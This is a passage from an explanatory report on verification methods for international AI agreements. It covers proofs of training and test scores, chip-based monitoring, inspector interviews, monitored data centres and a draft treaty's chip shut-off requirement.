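| *zkLLMPoT* | A score on a short text | Language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41 to 59 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | A score on a short text | Language model with 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |

At Kaizen's speed, proving 100,000 training steps would take 2.8 years, even for a model with only 10.1 million weights. Proving 10,000 steps of limited fine-tuning would take between two and four days, which a developer might accept for an occasional inspection. The proofs of test scores look fast enough to use, but Liang and colleagues calculated the times by adding up separate measurements on artificial data and did not time a complete proof for a real model. A model with 1.05 trillion weights would also be about 80 times larger than the largest in the table.

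The *zkLLMPoT* proof hides the weights and the training data but requires the developer to disclose the model's architecture. It also reveals the test texts to the developer, so inspectors would need new ones each time. Protected processors can keep the test texts secret and hide more of the developer's code, but only if both sides trust the manufacturers. For a single test between rival governments, the proof may be the better choice if the developer is willing to reveal the architecture.

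### How close the techniques are to use

None of these experiments checked the training of a leading model or involved inspectors from a rival government. The participants in Google's pilot all wanted it to succeed. The trusted computer for re-running samples and the device for fingerprinting a data centre's traffic have been designed but not yet built.

The RAND paper found a plausible solution to every technical problem it identified, but concluded that developers could probably evade the chip-based methods and external monitors until researchers had made substantial progress. It predicted that whistleblower programmes and interviews would be ready sooner, because a large project has many potential witnesses. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, for example, lists 287 contributors. Inspectors could protect secrets in interviews by agreeing on a narrow list of questions in advance. However, a government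 could still intimidate witnesses or give the secret work to a few loyal people. If AI takes over more of the research, inspectors will also have fewer people to interview.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about monitored sites, because inspectors could shut down a data centre if every other method failed. They considered only technical feasibility and set aside legal, commercial and political objections. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without exposing secrets. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, also believes that verification is possible. Amodo has an interest in the answer because it provides hardware for such research, including the chip that Kimpson tested.

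The disagreement is partly about what the methods have to achieve. Inspectors could start counting chips in declared data centres with little new technology, and a rough count would be enough to enforce a generous limit on computing power. A ban on one kind of training would require much more precise checks, and a developer would have more ways to evade them. The RAND paper therefore predicts that external monitoring will work best where a small amount of undeclared computing would do little harm.

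The draft treaty would require developers to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors would make sure the chips stayed off. Checking that a chip is off reveals almost nothing about a model. The requirement would also give developers a strong reason to help perfect the other techniques, since their chips would earn nothing while switched off.
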